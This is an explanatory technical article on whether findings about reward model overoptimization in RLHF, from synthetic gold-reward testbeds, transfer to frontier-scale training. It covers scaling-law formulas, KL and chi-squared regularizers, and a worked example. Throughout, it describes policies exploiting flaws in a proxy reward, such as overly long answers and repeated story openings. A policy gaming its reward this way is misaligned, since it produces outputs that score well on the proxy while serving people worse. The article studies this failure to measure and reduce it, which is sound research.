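# Do Overoptimization Findings from Synthetic Gold Reward Models Hold in Frontier-Scale Training?

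## How the synthetic testbed works and what it would mean for its results to transfer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments about which of its responses are better. People cannot rate every response the model produces during training, so developers fit a second model, the reward model, to a limited set of human judgments and then train the language model to score highly on it. Because the reward model imitates human judgment imperfectly, a language model trained against it for long enough starts to produce responses that score well but that people like less, a failure called overoptimization.

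Much of what researchers know about overoptimization comes from experiments that replace human judges with a model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model as the judge and measured the effects of optimizing against a smaller model trained to imitate it. Later researchers have used similar testbeds to compare regularizers, the terms or rules that limit how far a model may exploit its reward signal. Whether those comparisons hold for the models that large developers train depends on what the testbed leaves out.

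### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that the approach works with deep neural networks, on Atari games and simulated robots. Contractors watched clips one or two seconds long and picked the better clip in each pair. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the approach to language models that summarize Reddit posts, in three steps that later work has largely kept.

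The model being trained, called the policy, starts as a copy of the reference policy, a model that has already learned from example responses. Researchers sample pairs of responses to the same prompt and ask people which is better. These judgments are noisy even under good conditions. The labelers Stiennon and colleagues trained agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

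**Reward model.** The researchers then fit a reward model under the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $R(x,y)$, and that the chance of a rater preferring one response depends only on the gap between the two scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

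With a gap of zero, each response is equally likely to be chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Christiano and colleagues compared this to Elo ratings in chess, which estimate the chance that one player beats another from the difference in their points. Training adjusts the reward model $r_\theta$ to minimize the average of $-\log\sigma(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response the rater chose and $y_l$ is the one the rater rejected.

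The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the result. Researchers therefore have to choose a zero point before comparing reward models, and Gao and colleagues used the untrained policy's average score. The formula also implies that raters almost never err when the gap is wide. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic and assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random.

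**Optimization.** The fitted model, from here on the proxy reward model, now supplies the training signal. Stiennon and colleagues trained the policy to maximize

$$r_\theta(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy and $\beta$ a coefficient that the developer picks. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence) of the policy from the reference policy, in units called nats. It is zero when the two assign the same probabilities. It is one nat when the policy's responses are, on a (geometric) average, about 2.7 times as likely as they were under the reference policy.

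The term with $\beta$ is the reverse KL penalty, the standard regularizer. Stiennon and colleagues used it to discourage the policy from collapsing onto one kind of response and to keep its responses close to those the reward model was trained on.

### Best-of-n, PPO and DPO

Best-of-n sampling draws $n$ responses to a prompt and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, without changing the policy's parameters. Gao and colleagues computed its KL divergence as $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 0.19 nats for two draws, 1.8 for sixteen and 5.9 for a thousand.

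In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, the policy generates new responses, the proxy scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. PPO limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent version of itself, whereas the reverse KL penalty is based on distance from the reference policy. Gao and colleagues found that the limit on updates also slows the policy's drift from the reference policy.

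Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lays out. The policy that maximizes reward minus the reverse KL penalty has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta\log[\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)]$ plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant drops out of the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only gaps, and what remains is a loss on the policy's own probabilities:

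$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

DPO can run on a fixed dataset or online, in which case a judge compares pairs freshly sampled from the current policy.

### Why the proxy stops being a good guide

Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy score keeps rising while the true score, as defined by the experiment, falls. Gao and colleagues gave the example of a proxy whose training data always favored longer answers. The proxy then gives longer answers higher scores even when the extra words no longer help, and the policy drifts toward very long answers.

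Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, described the same failure as distribution shift. The proxy is trained on the reference policy's responses but scores those of a policy that moves further away with every update. They showed that more data of the same kind does not generally fix this. Even with unlimited comparisons, a reward model that cannot represent human preferences exactly learns the best fit to the reference policy's responses, which generally differs from the fit the current policy needs.

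### Putting a model in the place of the human

Measuring this failure takes repeated estimates of true quality, at many points in training and for every setting under comparison, which quickly gets expensive with human raters. For *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) paid crowdworkers $3,000 to label 10,000 training pairs, and a further $242 each time they evaluated a model on 805 instructions. A win rate from 805 comparisons has a standard error of nearly two percentage points, so two regularizers that differ by two points are hard to tell apart, and halving the error takes four times as many ratings. At that price, evaluating twenty checkpoints for each of five regularizers would cost about $24,000, and each estimate would still have the same standard error.

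Gao and colleagues avoided the cost by treating a reward model's scores as the ground truth. This "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it on human comparisons for its InstructGPT models. The policy generated pairs of responses, and the response with the higher gold score in each pair was labeled as preferred. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 of these comparisons and used 90% of them to train proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized policies against each proxy, using best-of-n and PPO, and tracked the gold score throughout. Scoring more responses with the gold model takes little compute, so the experiments can detect small effects.

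In 2017, Christiano and colleagues had already used a synthetic judge that always picked the clip with the higher game score. That score was the actual goal of the task, whereas a gold reward model is a learned approximation of human judgment. Gao and colleagues note that their setup therefore measures the gap between proxy and gold but not the gap between the labels and what people want. They also note that reward models resemble one another, so the gold model may have the same flaws as the proxy and miss some of the exploitation that people would notice.

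A recent testbed gives some support to the worry about gaps in the gold score. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories and scored them with a 32-billion-parameter gold model. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the checkpoint with the highest gold rating opened with the same line. A human comparing two stories at a time might also miss this repetition, but would notice it after reading twenty.

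The testbed's judge is either a learned gold reward model or a simulated annotator. Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model, which always returns the same score for the same input. A simulated annotator is a language model prompted to choose the better of two responses. Dubois and colleagues wanted to reproduce the variability of human labels as well as the average opinion, so they built a pool of 13 annotators from different models and prompts and flipped 25% of the training labels at random. Their evaluation annotators cost $12 per thousand comparisons, compared with $300 for crowdworkers.

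| Testbed | Judge in place of people | Size of policy (parameters) | Optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6B gold reward model | 1.2B and 6B | best-of-n, PPO |
| Dubois and colleagues | 13 simulated annotators with label noise | 7B | PPO, best-of-n, DPO and others |
| Ackermann and colleagues | 8B gold reward model; in a second experiment, GPT-4.1 Nano as simulated annotator | 1B to 6.9B | PPO and a close relative, DPO |
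| Raychev and colleagues | 32B gold model that returns a choice | 0.6B to 8B | online DPO |

The forms can be combined, as in the last row. Raychev and colleagues trained their gold model on Reddit votes, as one would train a gold reward model, but it judges pairs, as a simulated annotator does.

### Three strengths of transfer

"The result transfers" can mean at least three things, and they differ a good deal in how much they ask of the testbed.

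The shape of the testbed's curve transfers if true quality in the target setting also rises with optimization, peaks and then falls. Dubois and colleagues found that win rates climbed and then declined as policies scored higher on the proxy, both with human labels and with their noisy simulated annotators. The decline disappeared when they replaced the simulated annotators with a single GPT-4 prompt, so even the shape depends on how one builds the judge.

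If **the numbers carry over**, the peak in real training comes at the same number of nats and reaches the same height as in the testbed, so a developer could read a stopping point off the testbed. This much stronger claim fails easily. The PPO policy that Dubois and colleagues trained and evaluated in simulation lost to a fixed OpenAI model, winning 46.8% of comparisons, while the one they trained and evaluated with people beat the same model, winning 55.1%.

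Real ratings can supply some of the numbers directly. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, modeled the gain in human-rated quality at a KL divergence of $d$ as $a\sqrt{d} + b\,d$. The coefficient $a$ reflects how well the proxy initially tracks human ratings, and $b$ reflects how the gain bends as optimization concentrates on high-scoring items. Two proxies with the same average correlation with human ratings can have different values of $b$, so correlation alone does not determine the curve. Their forecasts cover only very gentle optimization, up to 0.10 nats, which is about half the divergence of best-of-2. When they ran actual DPO training and scored the results with a reward model, the gain was about half of what the idealized calculation gives at the same divergence.

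In one sense of transfer, the ranking of methods carries over. If regularizer A beats regularizer B in the testbed, A also beats B in the target setting. Dubois and colleagues judged their simulator this way, checking whether methods ranked the same with simulated and human feedback. Rankings can hold even when the scores change. Ackermann and colleagues proposed a method that periodically refits the proxy to suit the current policy and measures drift from a more recent policy. With their gold model as judge, the reference policy won 17.8% of comparisons with the dataset's own responses, standard PPO won 62.9%, and the new method won 71.4% or 73.6%, depending on the number of rounds. When they used GPT-4.1 Nano to label the data and judge the results, the figures became 30.1%, 57.0%, 62.9% and 70.4%, which leaves the ranking unchanged. Both judges were models, though, so this is transfer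 from one testbed to another.

The ranking of two regularizers can also fail to transfer even when the shape of their curves does. Suppose both curves follow the formula $a\sqrt{d} + b\,d$ with a negative $b$, a form that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n far beyond 0.10 nats. Such a curve peaks at a height of $a^2/(4|b|)$. If regularizer A has $a = 1.0$ and $b = -0.50$ under the gold model, and regularizer B has $a = 0.8$ and $b = -0.30$, then B has the higher peak, 0.53 to 0.50. Now suppose human raters dislike B's heavily optimized responses a little more than the gold scores indicate, so that its $b$ is really $-0.35$. B's peak drops to 0.46, below A's, although both curves still rise and then fall.

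More generally, write $G$ for a policy's gold score, $H$ for its human score on the same scale, and $e = H - G$ for the gold model's error. Then

$$H_A - H_B = (G_A - G_B) + (e_A - e_B)$$

Errors in the gold score cancel if they are the same for both regularizers. They reverse the ranking only if they favor the worse regularizer by more than the gap between the two gold scores. Since a regularizer controls where the policy can drift, two regularizers can easily lead to different kinds of responses, and there is no particular reason for the gold model to be equally wrong about both. The ranking is therefore fairly safe only when the gap in gold score is large.

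Raychev and colleagues compared two kinds of judge as training signals, one that gives a bare verdict and one that reasons first. In seven of eight matched settings, policies trained with bare-verdict judges reached a higher peak score under the gold model. A different, larger judge then compared outputs from two of those settings and preferred the bare-verdict side in 42 of 80 comparisons. The 95% interval for that win rate, 41.7% to 63.1%, is too wide to confirm or overturn the gold model's ranking.

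### What separates the testbed from the target

Four replacements lie between these experiments and the training of a large commercial model. Each could disturb the order of two regularizers.

- **Human raters** take the place of the gold model. They disagree with each other, and their tastes may differ from the gold model's in ways that favor one regularizer.
- **Larger policies** take the place of the small ones. The policies in the table stop at 8 billion parameters, and Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes.
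- **Online training** takes the place of the fixed dataset. In the basic setup the proxy trains once, on responses from the starting policy. Fresh comparisons on the current policy's responses repair some of the proxy's errors as they appear, which may leave a regularizer with less to do.
- **Long runs** take the place of short ones. Dubois and colleagues finished training with most of their methods in under two hours on a single eight-GPU machine, and the main curves of Raychev and colleagues cover about 460 steps. A regularizer that looks best at step 460 could still lose later on.

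Developers disclose little about the regularizers they use in training, so the setting to which the synthetic results would have to transfer is partly unknown. Dubois and colleagues complained in 2023 that language model vendors had published little about their training methods. Their example was OpenAI's instruct series, in which only one model, Davinci003, had used PPO, a fact that had only recently become known. A developer might apply the reverse KL penalty with a large or tiny coefficient, combine it with other limits, or drop it, and an outsider usually cannot tell which.

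## The measured rise and fall of gold reward

The gold reward curve comes from one set of experiments at OpenAI. Gao and colleagues drew prompts from the broad mix of instructions behind InstructGPT, kept the policy at 1.2 billion parameters and varied the size of the proxy. They always labeled the response with the higher gold score as preferred, having found that drawing labels at random, as a noisy rater might, gave noisier results. They scaled the gold scores to unit variance, so a gold score of 1 means a gain of one standard deviation over the untrained policy.

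Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rises smoothly and then falls, but on a single prompt it fluctuates. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a 12-million-parameter proxy choosing among ten responses picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 responses, it picked a description of a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 but a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it picked a sentence about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55. That is higher than the score for the correct answer, a sponge, so the gold score is evidently an imperfect measure of quality too.

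### Two formulas and their peaks

Write $K$ for the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy and $d = \sqrt{K}$ for its square root. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance, so $d$ behaves like a distance. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score follows one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning with PPO:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

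The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ by method and proxy. Roughly, $a$ sets how fast the gold score climbs and $b$ sets how soon it starts to fall. In terms of $K$, the best-of-n formula is $a\sqrt{K} - bK$. This is the curve from the earlier example of a reversed ranking, with the sign of $b$ switched.

Setting the derivative to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n the derivative is $a - 2bd$, and for reinforcement learning it is $a - b - b\log d$, so

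$$d^*_{\text{bon}} = \frac{a}{2b}, \quad R^*_{\text{bon}} = \frac{a^2}{4b}; \qquad d^*_{\text{RL}} = e^{a/b - 1}, \quad R^*_{\text{RL}} = b\,e^{a/b-1}$$

For illustration, suppose best-of-n has $a = 1.0$ and $b = 0.25$, and reinforcement learning has $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.25$. These values are not fitted to data. Best-of-n then reaches its highest gold score, 1.0, at $d = 2$ (4 nats), which takes about 148 draws. Reinforcement learning reaches its highest gold score, 1.01, at $d = e^{1.4} \approx 4.06$ (16.4 nats). At that distance, best-of-n would score slightly below the reference policy.

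The reinforcement learning peak is also more sensitive than the best-of-n peak to a small error in $b$. If $b$ is 10% smaller, the best-of-n peak moves from 4.0 to 4.9 nats, while the reinforcement learning peak moves from 16.4 to 28.0 nats because $a/b$ appears in an exponent. A developer using the testbed to choose a stopping point for PPO would need both coefficients to carry over almost exactly.

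Gao and colleagues chose the logarithm in the reinforcement learning formula by trying several forms, with no theory behind it. They note that it must be wrong near the start of training, where its slope is infinite. Replacing $\log d$ with $\log(1+d)$ makes the slope finite but extrapolated substantially worse. A power law, $d(a - b\,d^{\gamma})$, also has a finite slope but needs a third coefficient. Its best fits had a small $\gamma$, which makes the power law nearly a logarithm.

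### The prediction out to 60,000 draws

The best evidence for either formula is that the best-of-n formula extrapolated well to data collected after it was chosen. Gao and colleagues settled on it using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and only then ran the experiment up to $n = 60{,}000$. The usual expression, $\log n - (n-1)/n$, gives 5.9 and 10.0 nats for these values, consistent with the rounded 6 and 10 that they report.

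Sixty times as many draws extends the range of $d$, the variable in the formula, by only 30%, from 2.43 to 3.16. The reinforcement learning test was weaker. They fitted the coefficients to the low-divergence part of each curve and extrapolated to the rest, but they had chosen the logarithm after looking at the curves.

The best-of-n axis can overstate the divergence in nats. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that $\log n - (n-1)/n$ is an upper bound on the divergence. Several earlier papers had treated it as the exact value. The bound is close when the policy almost never produces the same response twice in $n$ draws, as is generally the case for long, free-form answers. It is loose when a prompt has a short, obvious answer. Suppose the response the proxy scores highest has a 1% chance under the reference policy. Best-of-60,000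 then returns that response practically every time, and the true divergence is $\log 100 = 4.6$ nats, while the expression gives 10. In the paper's test on Gemma 9B, an open model from Google, with prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", the expression had become loose by about $n = 20$.

Gao and colleagues' axis is a fixed function of $n$, so their advance prediction of the gold score at 60,000 draws was correct whatever the true divergence was. The correction matters more for comparisons with other methods, because best-of-n may have achieved its gains with fewer nats of divergence than Gao and colleagues' plots show.

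### Why equal KL does not mean equal optimization

Even without that correction, reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n to raise or lower the gold score by the same amount. Best-of-n searches close to the reference policy, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of $n$. In PPO, each update starts from the policy produced by the last one, so the changes accumulate. Gao and colleagues found that without a reverse KL penalty, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. The penalty worked like early stopping in their setting, and they left it out of all but one set of their PPO experiments.

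Part of the reason is that KL divergence counts every change in the policy, including those unrelated to reward. Switching from one harmless phrase to another adds to the divergence without changing either score. Little of best-of-n's divergence comes from such changes. In examples small enough to solve exactly, Beirami and colleagues found that best-of-n's win rate for a given divergence was close to the best any policy could achieve.

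In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used an open-model version of the testbed. They ran best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, which gave a KL divergence of 8.4 nats and took about 700 GPU-hours. Their PPO runs reached about 150 nats, although they warn that they calculated the divergence differently for PPO.

Gao and colleagues suggest the proxy score as another measure of optimization, since both reinforcement learning and best-of-n directly optimize it. Plotted against the proxy score, the gold curves of the two methods look much more alike, although reinforcement learning initially needs a larger rise in the proxy score to reach the same gold score and then peaks at a higher gold score. A statement such as "the gold score peaks at 10 nats" therefore means little without the optimization method, and a developer cannot use a best-of-n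 experiment to determine how many nats are safe for a PPO run.

### Larger proxies and more comparisons

With the number of training comparisons fixed at 90,000, the coefficients change smoothly with proxy size, approximately as the logarithm of the parameter count. For best-of-n, both $a$ and $b$ change. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use one value of $a$ for all proxies, so only $b$ varies with size, shrinking as the proxy grows. Since the reinforcement learning peak is at $e^{a/b-1}$, a steady decline in $b$ moves the peak out quickly. They used these trends to predict the highest gold score for a given proxy size. They left out two proxies below 3 million parameters, which were hardly better than chance and did not fit the trend.

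Gao and colleagues explain the coefficients with Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They link $a$ to noise. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both the gold score and the noise are normally distributed. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for noise, in proportion to their variances. If the variances are equal, a proxy gain of 2 brings a gold gain of 1 on average. This noise makes the proxy overstate the gain, but it can't make the gold score fall, because a higher proxy score still means a higher gold score on average. They attribute the fall, and so most of $b$, to distribution shift. This is an interpretation, since they did not measure the two causes separately.

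They then fixed the proxy at 12 million parameters and varied the number of comparisons. More comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, but the coefficients followed a less clean trend than they had with proxy size.

Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. To check whether these proxies had trained for too few steps, they compared the loss on held-out comparisons, where random guessing gives $\log 2 = 0.693$. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686 and four passes over the same 2,000 gave 0.684, while a single pass over 8,000 different comparisons gave 0.655, so too few steps did not explain the poor results. Larger proxies improved faster above the threshold but did not reach it with noticeably fewer comparisons. The researchers mention that this contradicts other findings inside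 OpenAI and may be an artifact of the setup, so 2,000 is not a reliable figure for planning a project.

### A law for the amount of data

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) argue in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that with $M$ comparisons and a divergence budget of $K$ nats, the best attainable gain in gold score grows as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$.

Their argument uses a stripped-down model of the problem. There is a large pool of possible responses, whose gold scores are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes each response in the pool suitable with probability $p$. A judge compares $M$ pairs from the pool, without knowing which prompt will come. The policy sees the results and picks a suitable response, but it must stay on average within $K$ nats of a base policy that takes no account of gold scores. Its average gain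 $\Delta$ over that base policy then satisfies

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

$K$ limits $\Delta$ because a policy close to the base policy cannot make rare events common. The base policy's gold scores are normally distributed, so very high scores are rare. A standard inequality for two distributions that differ by $K$ nats gives $t\Delta \le K + t^2\sigma^2/2$ for any positive $t$. Dividing by $t$ and setting $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which makes the bound tightest, gives $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

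The number of comparisons, $M$, limits the possible gain. The comparisons involve at most $2M$ responses, of which about $2pM$ suit a given prompt. The data contain no information about other responses, so picking one of them gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the highest-reward response among the $2pM$, which lies only about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2pM)}$ above the average if rewards are normally distributed.

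Aouad and colleagues also construct a policy that comes near their upper bound. They compare every pair among $\sqrt{2M}$ responses, which takes at most $M$ comparisons and gives a complete ranking. For a given prompt, the policy draws $e^K$ of the suitable responses at random (or all of them, if there are fewer) and returns the highest-ranked. This is best-of-n with $n = e^K$. Its divergence is at most $K$, and its gain is the expected maximum of $n$ normal draws. The ranking covers about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses rather than $2M$, which halves the logarithm of the number of responses, so for large budgets the upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. The construction also works with noisy labels. Responses are then ranked by the share of their comparisons they win, and the loss from ranking errors vanishes as $M$ grows.

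More data therefore buys slowly increasing gains. If $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling by only 37%.

The theorem accounts for the rise in gold reward and a ceiling on it, but not the fall. It assumes that a response's proxy score is its expected gold score given the comparisons. Expected proxy and gold scores are therefore equal, so gold reward levels off under harder optimization instead of falling. Real curves fall because training doesn't produce such a proxy. Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing $K$ in step with $\log(pM)$. This makes sense because after gold reward reaches the ceiling, further optimization can't raise it and, with an imperfect proxy, can lower it. The theorem doesn't quantify that loss.

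### How well the data law fits

Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters (Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward) as the gold model and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they took 8,192 stored responses and used each proxy to choose among them in two ways. The first was best-of-n, up to 8 nats. The second was exponential tilting, which weights each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the proxy score. This factor comes from the exact solution for the reverse KL penalty.

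For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold gain at any strength of optimization. They then fitted straight lines to ten of these peaks against different functions of $M$. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation each fit explains, for seven of the ten settings. In the noisy settings, they turned the gold model's preferences into probabilities, which flipped 33.6% of the labels.

| Proxy | Labels | Optimization | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ |
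|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | exact | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 |
| 0.6B | exact | tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 |
| 0.6B | noisy | tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 |
| 1.7B | noisy | tilting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 |
| 4B | exact | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 |

The fits clearly rule out growth as fast as $\sqrt{M}$, but they distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$ much less clearly. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fits slightly better in both rows with noisy labels, and none of the four tests on the 0.6B proxies found a significant difference between the two. With exact labels, the tests on the larger proxies did favor $\sqrt{\log M}$. The $R^2$ of 97% to 99% claimed in the abstract holds only for exact labels, and no experiment combined the 4B proxy with noisy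 labels.

The near-tie is unsurprising because the two functions, when scaled to agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, never differ in between by more than about 4% of the total rise. Ten points with some noise will rarely distinguish such curves. The choice makes only a modest difference even when extrapolating. Another tenfold increase in data would add about 30% of the rise so far under $\sqrt{\log M}$ and 37% under $\log M$.

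A more serious problem is that other things change along with $M$. Aouad and colleagues kept 300 comparisons per prompt and raised $M$ by adding prompts, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. They also trained for one pass in batches of 600, so the smallest proxy took one training step and the largest took 500. Because the amount of data, the variety of prompts and the length of training all grow together, the fits can't show which of them produces the gain. Gao and colleagues had at least checked data against training steps.

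The theorem's normal distribution is also an idealization. Gold scores were skewed toward low values for four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, so the law seems to hold even when its assumptions are not fully met. More importantly, they trained no policy and used no human ratings, and they leave both to future work. Choosing among stored responses can reveal only the proxy flaws that the reference policy's own responses happen to exploit. A policy in training can drift toward responses that the reference policy would almost never write, and the steepest falls in gold score could well occur on those responses.

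### Which parts of the curve others have reproduced

The rise and fall of gold reward is the best-supported part of the findings. Gao and colleagues saw visually similar curves in a question-answering setting built on web browsing. Coste and colleagues broadly reproduced the original results with open models, using a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports the same concave gold curve under standard PPO with a different family of models. Its policy and proxy each had 1.3 billion parameters, and its gold model had 6.7 billion.

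The rise and fall also appears without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained policies of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven strengths of regularization for each method and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. Win rates mostly rose and then fell as the divergence grew, and runs with loose regularization often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data. IPO with the largest policy showed little or no fall. Raychev and colleagues also saw gold ratings decline after their peak in online DPO, but chose not to fit a law in KL divergence.

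The evidence for the exact formulas is weaker. Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement learning formula to their win rates, and its error was half that of a quadratic in $K$. A quadratic in $d$, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, did about as well, so their data cannot distinguish the two formulas, which differ considerably after the peak. Under the best-of-n formula, the whole gain is gone at 4 times the divergence of the peak, and under the reinforcement learning formula at $e^2 \approx 7.4$ times. Of these checks, only Gao and colleagues' test at 60,000 draws used a formula that researchers had fixed before they saw the data, and it covers only best-of-n.

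The evidence on the coefficients still comes from the original experiments. Coste and colleagues varied the size of the proxy and of its dataset and found that gold scores improved with both, but they compared final scores after a fixed amount of optimization, which shows the trend's direction but not its form. No study in this group has checked whether $a$ stays constant across proxy sizes under PPO, and a forecast of the peak would depend on that. All of these curves use a model as the judge.

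## How regularizers are ranked in the testbed

Gao and colleagues found that a reverse KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. They used PPO to train 1.2-billion-parameter policies against a proxy of the same size, varying the strength of the penalty. Stronger penalties made the policy settle closer to the reference policy, so its gold score leveled off earlier, but all the runs followed the same curve of gold score against KL divergence. Stopping training sooner without the penalty could therefore have produced the same gold score.

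At a given divergence, a penalized policy scored higher on the proxy than an unpenalized one but no higher on the gold model, so the penalty widened the gap between the two scores.

Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and they mostly kept PPO's default settings. Even in their runs without the explicit penalty, PPO indirectly limited each update. That limit seemed to produce less overoptimization than the penalty did, and they did not know why.

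If the standard penalty amounts to early stopping, a new regularizer has to beat the peak of the unpenalized curve, not just its last point. Studies differ in where they compare methods. They can compare each method's best gold score, the scores after a fixed amount of training, or the scores at the same KL divergence from the reference policy. This choice can change which method ranks higher.

### Two penalties and the policies they lead to

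Let $p$ be a response's probability under the reference policy and $w$ the factor by which training multiplies it, so that the new probability is $pw$. For a single prompt, the policy maximizes

$$\sum p\,w\,r - \beta \sum p\, f(w), \qquad \text{with } \sum p\,w = 1 \text{ and } w \ge 0$$

where $r$ is the proxy score, the sums run over all responses, and $f$ sets the charge for changing a probability. The reverse KL penalty has $f(w) = w\log w$. The chi-squared penalty has $f(w) = \tfrac12(w-1)^2$, which makes the total charge $\beta/2$ times the chi-squared divergence.

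Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $r - \beta f'(w) = \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Under reverse KL, $f'(w) = \log w + 1$, so the solution is the exponential weight from the derivation of DPO. Under chi-squared, $f'(w) = w - 1$, so the weight is linear in the proxy score:

$$w_{\text{KL}} \propto e^{r/\beta}, \qquad w_{\chi^2} = \max\left(0,\ 1 + \frac{r-\lambda}{\beta}\right)$$

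The maximum is there because a probability can't be negative. Responses with low enough proxy scores get a probability of exactly zero.

The two penalties are nearly identical for small changes, since $w\log w$ and $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ have the same curvature at $w = 1$, but they differ greatly for large ones. If proxy scores run from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is 0.05, the reverse KL solution can make a response up to $e^{20}$ (about 485 million) times as likely as before, while the chi-squared solution can make it at most 21 times as likely.

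The penalties differ just as much. Raising a response's probability from one in a million to 1% adds 0.08 nats of KL divergence but about 50 to the chi-squared penalty. Gao and colleagues noted more generally that a small, well-targeted change can alter a policy's behavior substantially with little KL divergence.

*Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) used the same derivation to build versions of DPO for a family of functions $f$. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) notes that this earlier work gives no theoretical reason to prefer one $f$ over another, and argues for chi-squared.

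### A worked example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A is common and mediocre, and B is less common but better. C is very rare, and the proxy wrongly gives it a huge score.

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.099 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.001 | 10 | −5 |

The reference policy has an average gold score of 0.094. An ideal policy would always answer B and score 1.

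The reverse KL penalty can hardly improve on the reference policy here, because any $\beta$ that raises the odds of B against A raises the odds of C against A much more. C's proxy score is ten times B's, so a $\beta$ that doubles the odds of B multiplies the odds of C by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, and the policy then answers C 48% of the time. The best gold score, 0.095, comes from a penalty so strong ($\beta \approx 16$) that the policy barely moves from the reference.

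Under the chi-squared penalty, C's weight gains only ten times as much as B's. As long as every response keeps some probability, $\lambda$ is the reference policy's average proxy score, 0.109, and the gold score is $0.094 + 0.0388/\beta$. The gold score rises as the penalty weakens until $\beta = 0.109$, where A's probability reaches zero. If the penalty weakens further, probability shifts from B to C and the gold score falls. The highest gold score is 0.45, when the policy answers B 91% of the time and C 9% of the time.

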